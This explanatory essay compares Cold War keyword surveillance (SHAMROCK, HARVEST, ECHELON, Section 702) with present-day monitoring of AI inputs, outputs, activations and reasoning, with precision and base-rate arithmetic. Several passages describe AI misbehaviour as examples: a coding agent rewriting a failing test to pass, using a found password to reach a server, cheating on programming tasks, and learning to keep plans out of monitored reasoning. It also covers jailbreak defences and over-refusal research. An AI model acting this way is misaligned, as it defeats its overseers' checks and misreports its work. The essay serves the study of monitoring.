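# What the history of keyword surveillance teaches about monitoring AI outputs

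## How keyword filters and AI monitors work

Keyword surveillance is the automatic search of intercepted messages for listed words, names and numbers. Governments use it as part of signals intelligence (SIGINT), which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Most of the public record concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952, and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). The NSA began searching messages by computer in the early 1960s.

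AI monitoring is much newer than keyword surveillance. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, use other automated systems to check what users ask and what the models write or do. A monitor is any automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags some of them. Surveillance agencies and AI companies both hold far more text than their staff could read, and are interested in very little of it.

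An intelligence filter searches for selectors. A selector may be a content term, such as the name of a weapon, or an identifier for someone who is communicating, such as a phone number. A watch list contains names, words or phrases that other departments give the agency for selecting messages. A hit is anything a filter or monitor flags.

### One message through an intelligence filter

Suppose a trading company in the late 1980s sends a telex (a typed message between two teleprinters) to a shipping agent abroad through a satellite belonging to Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran the largest fleet of communications satellites. Duncan Campbell, a British journalist, described for the European Parliament how an intelligence agency processes such traffic (Campbell 1999). The process starts well before anyone types the telex, when ministries of defence, foreign affairs or trade tell the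 agency what they want to know. Agency staff then turn those requests into targets and selectors.

Interception comes next. A ground station points a dish at the satellite and takes in everything the satellite sends down, including television. The Church Committee, the US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, compared the initial take to a vacuum cleaner. Its staff wrote in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* that NSA picks up all the communications on any link it is monitoring. The agency only copies the telex, which still reaches the shipping agent without delay.

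Equipment at the station then drops channels of no interest, separates voice from fax and data, and converts the rest to a standard format. Each channel gets a short code for its origin and type. For example, "FRD" stood for French diplomatic traffic.

A computer then compares the telex with its stored selectors. These might include the trading company's telex number, the name of a chemical, or a combination of words like those people type into a search engine. If nothing matches, the telex goes no further. Campbell says in a later article, *Inside Echelon*, that such computers exist, in one sense, mainly to throw intercepted material away.

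A match also determines where the telex goes. Each selector belongs to a numbered requirement that a customer has submitted, so the computer can forward the message straight to that customer's agency. Campbell thinks this changed the work considerably. Station staff had once known what they were collecting and who received it, but with automatic forwarding, most selected messages left the station without anyone there having read them.

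An analyst sees the telex only at the last stage. The computer has established only that a certain string of characters occurs in it. The analyst has to decide whether it contains information anyone has asked for, and may translate it or "gist" it, which means replacing the full text with its main points. According to the Church Committee, NSA in the mid-1970s sent a message to other agencies only after an analyst had judged that its content met a legitimate requirement. The report that goes out may be the text itself, a summary or a longer analysis. Readers' reactions to it influence the next round of requirements, and therefore the list.

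William Studeman, who left the post of NSA director in 1992, gave figures for this funnel in a speech that year, which Campbell quotes. One unnamed collection system could generate a million inputs every half hour. Filters kept 6,500 of them, and 1,000 met the criteria for forwarding. Analysts normally selected 10 and wrote one report. The machines therefore discarded 99.9 per cent of the inputs before any person was involved, and analysts passed over 99 in every 100 of the items that reached them. Campbell applies these figures to keyword filtering of ordinary messages. That is a reasonable guess, though Studeman spoke of systems collecting "technical intelligence", which might mean something other than telexes and faxes. The items analysts passed over were not necessarily filtering mistakes, since an analyst may skip a relevant message that repeats information from an earlier one.

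### How the search became automatic

People did the first keyword filtering. A senior NSA official told Senate investigators that a watch list was a list of people, places or events for analysts to "keep in mind as they scan large volumes of material." Campbell describes Kirknewton, Scotland, in 1965, where machines tuned to commercial radio links produced printouts on eight-ply paper. Thousands of analysts around the world marked up such printouts using keyword lists that NSA issued weekly.

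The telegram programme codenamed SHAMROCK is the best-documented case of the change from paper to computer. In August 1945, as wartime censorship was ending, US Army representatives asked the big American telegraph companies for continued access to foreign government messages. The companies' lawyers advised against it, but for thirty years, until May 1975, the companies supplied copies of international telegrams to the Army and then to NSA. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over almost everything they carried, while Western Union International supplied only certain foreign traffic.

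For the first half of that period, the telegrams came on microfilm and punched paper tape, and people sorted them by hand to find the foreign messages. A former NSA official remembered "literally miles and miles and miles of punched tape." Several witnesses told the Church Committee that the volume would probably have ruled out selecting messages by their content. In 1963, RCA Global began storing its traffic on magnetic tape. By 1964, NSA could run those tapes through a computer and sort the messages against its selection criteria, including watch lists that contained some American names. Couriers took the tapes from New York to NSA headquarters in Maryland and brought them back the same day. In 1966, the CIA rented an office for NSA in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape-processing business, so that NSA could copy the tapes in New York.

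The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two or three years of SHAMROCK. The estimate doesn't include telegrams that analysts didn't look at. Nobody could give the committee a total for the program's full thirty years.

Computer searching at NSA began slightly before the RCA tapes. Juanita Moody, who ran the NSA group responsible for non-Communist countries from 1961, told Senate staff about "dictionary scans", in which a computer looks for listed words in message text. *NSA Monitoring* (1975), the Church Committee's summary of the interview, records that the effort began as a pilot project on Cuban diplomatic links, probably in 1962 or 1963. The date is approximate because Moody was recalling events from a dozen years earlier. She was more certain that it took many years before the computers could scan a large number of messages.

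In 1962 IBM delivered HARVEST, a one-of-a-kind computer, to NSA, fifteen months late and about 32 per cent over the estimated cost. According to a 1960s efficiency report, quoted in a press article that i360Gov reposted, HARVEST took 3 hours 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages, of about 500 characters each, for any of 7,000 words or phrases. That is roughly 500 messages a second.

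HARVEST's speed came from its design. Snyder (1964), in *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers*, an internal account, recalls that IBM was trying to serve two demanding government customers with one line of research. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted fast arithmetic, while NSA cared more about taking in enormous volumes of data and performing complex logical operations on them at high speed. So HARVEST had a special unit that drew two streams of characters from memory, combined or compared them, and sent a third stream back, at 0.3 millionths of a second per character. "Match stations" along the way detected preset characters as they passed.

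HARVEST also automated a programming trick called table look-up. To find out whether an item is on a list, a computer can compare it with each entry in turn, but with 7,000 entries this is too slow to be practical. Or it can use the item to calculate where in memory a matching entry would have to be, and check only that place. HARVEST read text from a tape system with up to 480 cartridges, which it fetched and threaded automatically. NSA kept the machine in service until 1976, according to the agency's museum page.

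HARVEST could search seven million messages in an afternoon, yet Moody remembered years of struggle to scan large numbers. Most likely these were different jobs. The seven million were decrypts, readable texts that NSA had obtained by breaking a single foreign cipher system, and they were already in machine-readable form. Everyday traffic came in on paper, film and punched tape from many links. Snyder complained in 1964 that the agency's way of converting hard copy to machine-readable form had not improved, and that it still employed "a small army of key-punchers and paper-tape punchers." Matching text was easier than getting it into the computer, which is why RCA's switch to magnetic tape mattered so much to SHAMROCK. An AI company has never had this problem, because every word that passes between a user and a model is machine-readable from the start.

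The HARVEST figure measures speed and nothing else. A scan can be very fast and still hand the analyst mostly rubbish.

### ECHELON and the Dictionary computers

Satellites brought the next increase in volume. In the late 1960s NSA and GCHQ planned stations at Morwenstow in Cornwall and Yakima in Washington State to intercept Intelsat traffic. They expected more messages than people could examine one by one. Former NSA staff told Campbell that the first ECHELON computers automated the processing at those sites. ECHELON has since become the popular name for the entire eavesdropping network of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The evidence for it varies widely in quality.

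Official documents show that the system existed and what it targeted. US Navy papers from 1990 and 1991 mention an "ECHELON training department" at Sugar Grove, West Virginia, and describe the station's task as "to maintain and operate an ECHELON site". Firmer confirmation came from the secret documents that the whistleblower Edward Snowden gave to journalists. The Intercept (2015) reported that one of them, from 2005, describes ECHELON as "a system targeting communications satellites". According to Campbell, in *NSA: "yes, there is an ECHELON system"*, the documents show that ECHELON began as part of FROSTING, a larger programme set up in 1966. One branch of FROSTING targeted the Soviet Union's new Molniya satellites, and ECHELON targeted Intelsat.

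The evidence about the Dictionary computers, which did the keyword matching, is mostly testimony. Campbell relies on former NSA and GCHQ employees, on Nicky Hager's interviews with signals intelligence staff in New Zealand, and on a 1991 British television programme whose informants spoke off the record. The accounts agree reasonably well. Each station had a Dictionary, a computer holding names, topics, addresses and telephone numbers, grouped into many thousands of requirements with four-digit codes. It compared incoming telexes, faxes and data with these entries and forwarded the matches. A mid-1980s project, P-415, let customers in other countries load their own selectors into a station's computer and receive the results automatically. Moody's "dictionary scans" give these accounts some official support, since they show that NSA used the word for the same operation two decades earlier.

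According to the television programme, specially vetted British Telecom staff ran the Dictionary computer at GCHQ's London office. A 1985 Act barred anyone from reading, looking at or listening to intercepted material outside the categories a minister had certified. Campbell infers that British Telecom employees ran the machine so that GCHQ could argue it did not hold a message until the computer had picked it out. AI companies also face the question of whether a machine's scan of private text counts as somebody reading it.

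According to Campbell, who broke the ECHELON story in 1988, neither ECHELON nor the larger system around it could intercept all e-mail, telephone and fax communications within Europe, as the first European reports had claimed ECHELON did. In his research for the European Parliament, he also found no evidence, as of 1999, that any agency was using voice keyword recognition or had a version accurate enough to be worth using. The popular belief that saying a suspicious word on the telephone would set off a recording therefore had no support.

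He had a good technical reason to doubt it. In one research test on recorded American phone calls, a word-spotting program listened for 22 keywords. Set to allow ten false detections per keyword per hour, it caught between 45 and 68 per cent of the real occurrences. Campbell calculates that if the keywords came up 1,000 times in an hour of talk, the program would miss at least 300 of them and raise 220 false alarms.

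### One exchange through an AI monitor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser. The user might be a thief, a security tester with a client's permission, or someone locked out of an old laptop. Companies arrange their checks differently, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

Before the model answers, an input check examines the request. The check may be a word list, a second language model working from written instructions, or a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to belong to a category. Suppose a classifier gives this request 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "malicious software". If the company has set the system to refuse requests that score above 0.95 and to allow but flag those between 0.5 and 0.95, this request goes through with a flag. These numbers are invented, but every company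 that uses a classifier has to choose its thresholds. A word list has no threshold to adjust because a term either matches or doesn't, so the only way to make the check stricter or looser is to edit the list.

The model then writes its answer, and an output check scores that too, sometimes while the model is still writing, so that the system can cut the reply off partway. The output check has more information to use because the request was ambiguous, while the reply is either a refusal or working code.

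Flagged exchanges go to review. Often another model first summarises the conversation and anything similar from the same account, and people read the cases that seem worst. The review may lead to no action, a warning, a suspended account or, in grave cases, a report to the police. Reviewers' decisions can also become training examples for the next version of the classifier, much as an intelligence customer's reaction to a report helps to shape the next keyword list.

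Monitoring AI outputs resembles filtering telexes, but the filter sits in a different place. An intelligence agency copies a message between two other parties, and the message arrives whatever the filter does. An AI company is itself one end of the conversation, so its monitor can stop a reply before anyone receives it, which the Dictionary could never do. Mistakes therefore have different consequences. When a Dictionary computer wrongly selected a telex, the immediate result was a wasted minute for an analyst and an intrusion that the sender never noticed. A mistaken automatic block leaves a user with a legitimate need without an answer, and no analyst has looked at the case first.

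The password request is an example of possible misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Monitoring for misuse targets the user, and the model is the tool, even if the user has tricked it into helping. Acting against the account makes sense because it represents a person with intentions.

Misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised conduct by the AI system itself. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, to find out why a test is failing. The agent might rewrite the test so that it always passes, or find a password in a configuration file and use it to log in to a server it has no permission to access. An input check would find nothing, because the request was harmless. The evidence is in the agent's output, its command log and its reasoning, the working text that many models produce before they act. The programmer did nothing wrong,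 so there is no reason to suspend their account. The useful responses are to stop the run, cancel the password and undo the changes, and later perhaps to retrain the model or restrict what it may do.

Keyword surveillance is a fairly close counterpart to monitoring AI for misuse, because in both cases the people being watched have their own purposes and are writing to someone other than the watcher. It is a looser counterpart to monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself. A developer builds the model and can run it through the same situation a thousand times to see what it does, but a signals agency could do neither with the people it listened to. A confirmed case of a model using a stolen password is also evidence about every copy of that model, whoever is using it, whereas a suspicious telex is evidence about one sender.

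### Measuring a filter

Four measures describe how well any of these systems works, and people often confuse them. In an invented example, a filter examines 1,000 messages, 20 of which are the kind it is meant to catch. "Harmless" here means any of the other 980, including those that are merely of no interest.

| | Flagged (hits) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the kind sought | 16 | 4 | 20 |
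| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is of the kind sought, here 20 items in 1,000, or 2 per cent. Improving the filter does not change it. Recall is the share of the items sought that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually of the kind sought, here 16 of 65, or about 25 per cent.

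The last two terms, false-positive rate and precision, cause most of the confusion. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, while precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved it. A 5 per cent false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean that 5 per cent of the flagged messages are harmless. In the table, three-quarters of them are. The false-positive rate matters to people who write harmless messages, and precision matters to the analyst who has to read the 65 flagged ones.

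Lowering a classifier's threshold catches some of the four missed messages but also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Adding terms to a watch list has much the same effect.

Real systems seldom provide enough information to fill in all the boxes. In the phone-call test, the researchers knew where every keyword occurred, so they could measure recall directly, and it was 45 to 68 per cent. They reported false alarms per hour rather than a false-positive rate or precision. Studeman's funnel gives the number of inputs and forwarded items, and the ten items that analysts selected are at best a rough minimum for how many were worth having. His figures don't show how many valuable messages were among the 999,000 that the system never forwarded.

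## What a match shows: words, identifiers and meaning

A selector stands in for something a computer can't search for. An analyst who puts the name of a nerve agent on a watch list wants to know who is making or buying the agent, but the computer can only find messages that contain the name. The analyst has to infer the rest, and inferring it from a content term, such as this name, is quite different from inferring it from an identifier.

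### Words and addresses

A content term is supposed to indicate a subject, and the subject is supposed to indicate somebody's plans, but either inference can fail. Sarin is a nerve agent, but it is also an Indian surname. Arun Sarin ran the phone company Vodafone in the 2000s, so a list containing the word would pick up a lot of old telecoms news. Most messages that are about the nerve agent probably come from people with no plans to use it, such as journalists and disarmament officials.

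An identifier is supposed to lead to a person, and that person to useful information. When an agency searches by identifier, it does most of its reasoning before the search, because someone has to work out whose phone number it is and why that person matters. After that, the computer can match the number without understanding the messages.

The best public account of this work concerns Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed it in 2008 to let the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. A 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency, explained that analysts could not use words such as "bomb" or "attack" as selectors, or names, even Osama bin Laden's. A selector had to be a specific facility, such as an e-mail address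 or telephone number, that NSA judged that the target used.

An NSA analyst started with a lead about a person, then had to find an address or number for them. The analyst checked several sources to establish that the user was a foreigner outside the United States who was likely to send or receive the kind of intelligence the programme covered. Soon after collection began, analysts had to review a sample of the messages to confirm that the address or number belonged to the right person. The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people in this way during 2013.

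The checks seem to have worked. The Justice Department examined how often NSA had chosen a selector whose user turned out to be an American or someone in the United States, and PCLOB gives the result as 0.4 per cent. That rate covers only errors about who used an address and where they were. Even when an address is correctly chosen, the messages collected include ones about everyday matters, such as its owner's dental appointments.

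Even so, nobody could produce a figure like that for the word "attack". An analyst can check whether an address belongs to a particular man, and can get it wrong, but a keyword doesn't belong to anyone, so the agency can only judge it by reading the communications that match it.

Identifiers only work on people the agency has already found, while a content term can pick out a stranger. The Dictionary computers held both kinds of selector, presumably because their customers wanted to follow known targets and discover new ones.

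### Messages that only mentioned a target

Section 702 banned keywords, but for nine years the NSA used it to collect messages because their body text contained an identifier. This practice was called "about" collection.

The NSA collected communications under Section 702 in two main ways. In the simpler one, PRISM, internet companies handed over everything sent to or from a target's address. As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under the law. The rest came from "upstream" collection, which took traffic from the internet backbone, the high-capacity links that carry data between networks.

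In upstream collection, filters first removed traffic that appeared to be purely American, partly by checking the IP addresses at each end. Equipment then searched the remaining traffic for selectors on NSA's list and kept whatever contained one. In 2011 this brought in about 26.5 million internet "transactions", a term for data that travels together as a unit.

PCLOB illustrates the search with an imaginary foreigner called John Target. NSA would collect the messages he sent and received. It could also collect a message between two other people if it contained his e-mail address, perhaps because one was telling the other whom to contact about a second-hand car. NSA would not collect a message merely because it contained the words "John Target".

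"About" collection therefore used an identifier as a content term. On the "To" or "From" line, an address shows that its owner's account took part in the exchange. In the body of a message, it shows only that the address is in the text. PCLOB wrote that a reference to a selector did not necessarily mean that the person communicating was helping a foreign power or doing anything wrong.

The Board nevertheless rejected press reports that NSA was searching Americans' messages for people who mentioned certain things. The Board argued that NSA was looking for the addresses of people it had already targeted, never for topics or ideas. That distinction is fair up to a point, because an e-mail address is much less ambiguous than "attack" and few people type one by accident. But an address is more precise only about whom it refers to, and is no more useful than a keyword for working out why somebody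 wrote it.

NSA also had a technical reason for collecting mentions. Some of them came from the target, who was using a second account that NSA didn't know about. And because of the way its equipment worked, NSA needed "about" collection to get even some of the messages that were to or from a target's known address. It had no automatic way to separate the target's own activity from a mention in a message between two strangers. PCLOB concluded that NSA would lose a significant part of its ordinary collection if it ended the practice, so it accepted the practice but recommended that NSA develop technology to tell the different types of "about" messages apart.

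Bundled messages made the problem worse. About 90 per cent of upstream transactions in 2011 contained a single message, but the rest contained several. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, many messages may arrive together. If one message in the bundle was to, from or about a selector, and at least one end of the transaction was abroad, NSA collected the whole bundle because its equipment could not isolate the message that matched.

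NSA examined a sample by hand, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, used the results to estimate whose bundles these were:

| Person whose activity produced the bundle | Bundles a year, 2011 estimate |
|---|---|
| The target | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Someone else, outside the United States | at least 1.3 million |
| Someone else, inside the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 |
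| Someone whose location NSA could not determine | 97,000 to 140,000 |

On these figures, the target was at the keyboard for roughly one bundle in five. A non-target's bundle might still contain a message from the target, but its other messages could be from anyone, about anything.

Single messages between two Americans also got through, because an e-mail from Chicago to Miami may travel via a foreign server. The court assumed this happened to up to 0.197 per cent of single messages. PCLOB thought the percentage had little basis, but even a rate that small could have meant tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

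### Why NSA stopped

The court objected mostly to what NSA did with the messages after collecting them. It first approved the programme in 2008, but NSA did not explain the bundles until 2011. Judge John Bates accepted that NSA could keep collecting them, but he found that the rules for handling Americans' messages inside them violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

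NSA then agreed to isolate the most troublesome kinds of bundle, delete upstream material sooner, and ban all searches of upstream data for known Americans, using their names, addresses or other identifiers. The ban mattered because an analyst who searched for an American might otherwise find private messages that NSA held only because a stranger's address appeared elsewhere in the same bundle.

In October 2016 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that analysts had been breaking this ban much more often than it had previously disclosed, according to Judge Rosemary Collyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). NSA's inspector general had examined only some systems, over three months of 2015, and preliminary results from other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they covered. NSA mainly blamed human error, but some of its search tools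 included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to opt out.

The government had not mentioned these reviews at a hearing three weeks earlier. Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". In January 2017 NSA still could not list all the systems analysts might have used for the forbidden searches.

On 30 March 2017 the government proposed to end "about" collection. NSA would take only messages to or from a target, and would collect a bundle only if it could ensure that the target was a party to every message in it. If NSA discovered that it had acquired anything else, it would have to destroy the material and report the mistake. The court approved the plan on 26 April. It also lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, because NSA would no longer collect the messages that had made the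 ban necessary.

Two days later, NSA (2017) announced the change and said it had reviewed mission needs, technological constraints, Americans' privacy and difficulties in implementation.

Collyer wrote in a footnote that the court did not question the propriety of "about" collection under the safeguards it had approved in 2011. Its concern was that NSA had failed to follow them, so the court did not rule that a mention is too weak a reason to take someone's message. Still, the safeguards were so elaborate because a match meant so little. A search of the "To" and "From" lines needs no special rules for the mail of people who never wrote to the target.

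Congress later put the change into law when Section 22 of the 2024 act renewing the programme ended the government's authority for "about" collection, according to JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024). Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues for now under court orders that reportedly date from March and last a year. Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

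### One sentence through five monitors

AI companies also have identifiers, such as account names and payment cards. A company that has banned a customer can check whether a new account uses the same card. But most people who misuse a chatbot are unknown to the company beforehand, so monitoring for misuse depends heavily on content. Identifiers are almost no help in detecting misbehaviour by the model itself. Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers set by training), so a list of suspicious copies would have to include all of them.

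Three users could type exactly the same question, "What dose of morphine would be lethal for a woman who weighs 50 kilos?", for different reasons. A nurse might be checking a prescription that looks too high, a novelist might be working out a plot, and a man might be planning to kill his aunt for her money.

The simplest monitor is a word list or a pattern match. A pattern can be more selective than a single word, for instance by requiring "lethal" within five words of "dose". A question containing "lethal dose" matches whoever asks it, and so does a line from a pharmacology lecture containing the same phrase. "How much would it take so that she doesn't wake up?" does not match, although it is more worrying. But a list costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see which entry caused a hit.

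A trained classifier also uses the rest of the text. If the user's earlier messages were about a ward's drug chart, a good classifier may give the morphine question a low score. If there are no earlier messages, it can use only the question itself, and the score reflects how its developers labelled similar sentences. A nurse, a novelist and a nephew who send the same question then get the same score.

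Classifiers can also learn to behave like word lists. If nearly every training example containing "lethal dose" is labelled "harmful", the phrase alone may be enough to produce a high score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of mistake in chatbots' refusals, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. One type of prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Some of the models tested refused many of these prompts, which the researchers attributed to "lexical overfitting", or giving too much weight to particular words. Those models are old now, but any system that learns from examples can learn the same mistake.

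A third option is to have a language model apply a written policy to each exchange. The policy might be to flag requests for help in hurting someone but allow clinical questions and fiction. Such a monitor can handle cases that nobody labelled in advance and output reasons for its decisions. The company can change the monitor's behaviour by editing the policy. This option costs more, because a second model has to process everything the first one handles.

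The policy helps most when the user has explained why they are asking. The monitor would probably allow the morphine question if the user added "I'm writing a crime novel", but anyone can type that sentence. The company has to decide how much weight the monitor should give unverified claims, and a more capable monitor doesn't make that decision easier.

A probe uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. Developers find the weights using labelled examples, as they do for a classifier. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well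 as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the computation.

Because a probe works on the model's representation of the text, it may detect a dangerous request that contains no dangerous words. But the morphine question is about a fatal overdose whoever asks it, and the activations will probably reflect that. A probe that has learned to detect the topic of poisoning will flag the nurse. It could avoid this only if the activations contained some sign of who is asking and why, and the model's only information about that comes from the text.

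The last monitor reads the reasoning that many models write before they answer. For the morphine question, a model might write that the user is probably a nurse or a carer worried about an overdose, and that the answer should include the warning signs. This reasoning is useful for checking how the model reached its answer, but its description of the user is only the model's guess.

Reasoning is much better evidence when the model itself is the suspect. An agent that changes a test may be correcting a mistake or hiding a failure. The edit can look the same either way, but the reasoning may show which it was. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions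 caught 60 per cent. Results like this may not last if a developer trains the model against the monitor, since the model can learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

An agent can mention cheating without intending to cheat. For example, it might write, "I could delete the failing test, but that would be cheating, so I'll fix the function." A word list that includes "cheating" would flag this, although it is the reasoning the developer wants to see. A competent language model would normally detect that the agent had considered the shortcut and rejected it.

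### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt to build a content monitor that goes beyond matching words. Anthropic built the monitor to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get a model to give answers it should refuse. Its main concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

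The "constitution" in the name is a set of rules in ordinary language about which content is allowed. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. A keyword filter that blocked "mustard" would stop both.

The researchers used a language model to turn the rules into many artificial requests and replies, some harmful and some harmless. They translated these into other languages, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the reply continuously as the model writes it.

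Volunteers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers to most of the test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version let through 4.4 per cent of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 86 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

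In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, introduced a successor with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The first system's output classifier had scored the reply separately from the question, which is a problem when the reply's meaning depends on the question. If a user has arranged to call the ingredients of a weapon "flavourings", the reply may look like cookery when read alone.

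The researchers also added a probe on the model's activations, which screens all traffic using little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. The arrangement resembles an intelligence agency's funnel. The probe can flag exchanges readily without harming people flagged by mistake, because its flag alone doesn't block anything. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000. The system used a fortieth of the computing needed to run an exchange classifier on everything, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 per cent.

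A word list could not come near these figures, but the choice of target helps a great deal. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so the classifier only has to recognise a kind of text, without working out the user's intentions. The morphine question is harder because the same answer is useful to a nurse and to a murderer, and a system that refused it to everyone would deny many nurses information they need.

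### China's keyword libraries

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). It requires providers that offer generative AI services to the public in China to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries.

The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include subversion, terrorism and obscenity, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so providers have a lot of freedom over the rest of the list.

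Providers must update the library at least once a week. The NSA also issued its keyword lists weekly in the 1960s, and its HARVEST computer could search for 7,000 terms at once.

A minimum size is an odd way to regulate a filter, because ten thousand badly chosen words meet the requirement and every extra word can catch more innocent messages. The standard partly makes up for this by also requiring tests of how the service behaves. Providers must prepare at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

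The questions a service should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A service that refused every question containing a sensitive word would wrongly refuse many of these, so the limit on wrongful refusals gives providers a reason to use something better than a keyword list. The standard allows for this, as it mentions classification models alongside keywords as a way to check what users type.

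The 5 per cent limit can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, a figure a hundred times smaller. The Chinese test uses questions chosen because they are close to forbidden subjects, while Anthropic measured ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to weapons.

A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Keywords have therefore kept an official role well after language models became able to do the checking. One likely reason is that a list is easy to inspect. An official can count the entries and look for a particular phrase, which is much harder with a classifier's weights.

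### What context can and can't settle

Monitors that take account of meaning avoid many of the errors that keyword filters make. They can distinguish Mr Sarin from the nerve agent, and "killing" a computer program from killing a person. They can usually recognise a quotation, a denial, or a history of chemical warfare that contains no instructions. In all these cases, the text contains the information needed to tell the difference, but a word list cannot use it.

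Looking at more of the text also helps, up to a point. NSA collected whole bundles of messages because its equipment couldn't separate them, and most of what it got concerned other people. An AI monitor that looks at an entire session can have a similar problem. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise 300 pages of evidence from a poisoning trial. The session is now full of references to poison, almost none of them written by the lawyer. A good monitor can use the request at the top to interpret the rest. The company also knows which words the user typed and which came from an uploaded file, so it can separate them, as NSA could not do with its messages.

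If the nurse and the nephew type the same sentence and nothing else, any monitor that sees only text will give them the same score, apart from random variation, however well it interprets language. If the nephew adds a convincing sentence about working in a hospital, a monitor that is good at understanding context may give him a lower score, whereas a word list would ignore the addition.

To tell these users apart, the company needs evidence from outside the conversation. It could check that an account belongs to a hospital and then allow clinical questions from it. The company would again be relying on an identifier, which it can verify and which spares the nurse from explaining herself every time. But the identifier covers everything the account does, including questions from a nurse who intends to harm someone, and it doesn't help the novelist.

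## False positives when the target is rare

Very few of the people who ask a chatbot about lethal doses are planning a murder. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred. The monitor will flag about ten thousand harmless conversations for every dangerous one it catches. Catching more of the dangerous ones barely changes that ratio. Germany's parliament has published figures from an intelligence service that had this problem on a very large scale.

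### From base rate to precision

Suppose a filter examines N messages. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then Nb of the messages are of the kind sought, and the filter flags a share r of them, which makes Nbr correct hits. The other N(1 − b) messages are harmless, and the filter flags a share f of those, which makes N(1 − b)f false positives. Precision is correct hits divided by all hits, and N cancels out:

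precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a message is of the kind sought, and the evidence is that the filter flagged it. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 messages, the base rate was 0.02, and the filter had a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The probability that a flagged message is of the kind sought is therefore 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25 per cent, which agrees with the count in the table.

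The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the filter runs, the odds that a message is a target are b to (1 − b). A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ f, which is how many times as likely the filter is to flag a target message as a harmless one. In the example, a flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 16, giving 16 to 49.

The ratio r ÷ f is a property of the filter, but the starting odds depend on how common the target is in the traffic. If the same filter searched for something that occurs once in a million messages, a flag would still multiply the odds by 16, but only about one flag in 62,500 would be correct.

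Better recall can't do much about this, because recall can't go above 100 per cent. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent improves the odds that a hit is correct by a quarter. Lowering the false-positive rate can improve those odds without limit, but the rate has to become extremely low. For half the hits to be correct, the false-positive rate f has to be about equal to the base rate b times recall r. With a one-in-a-million target and 95 per cent recall, the filter could flag just under one in every million harmless messages.

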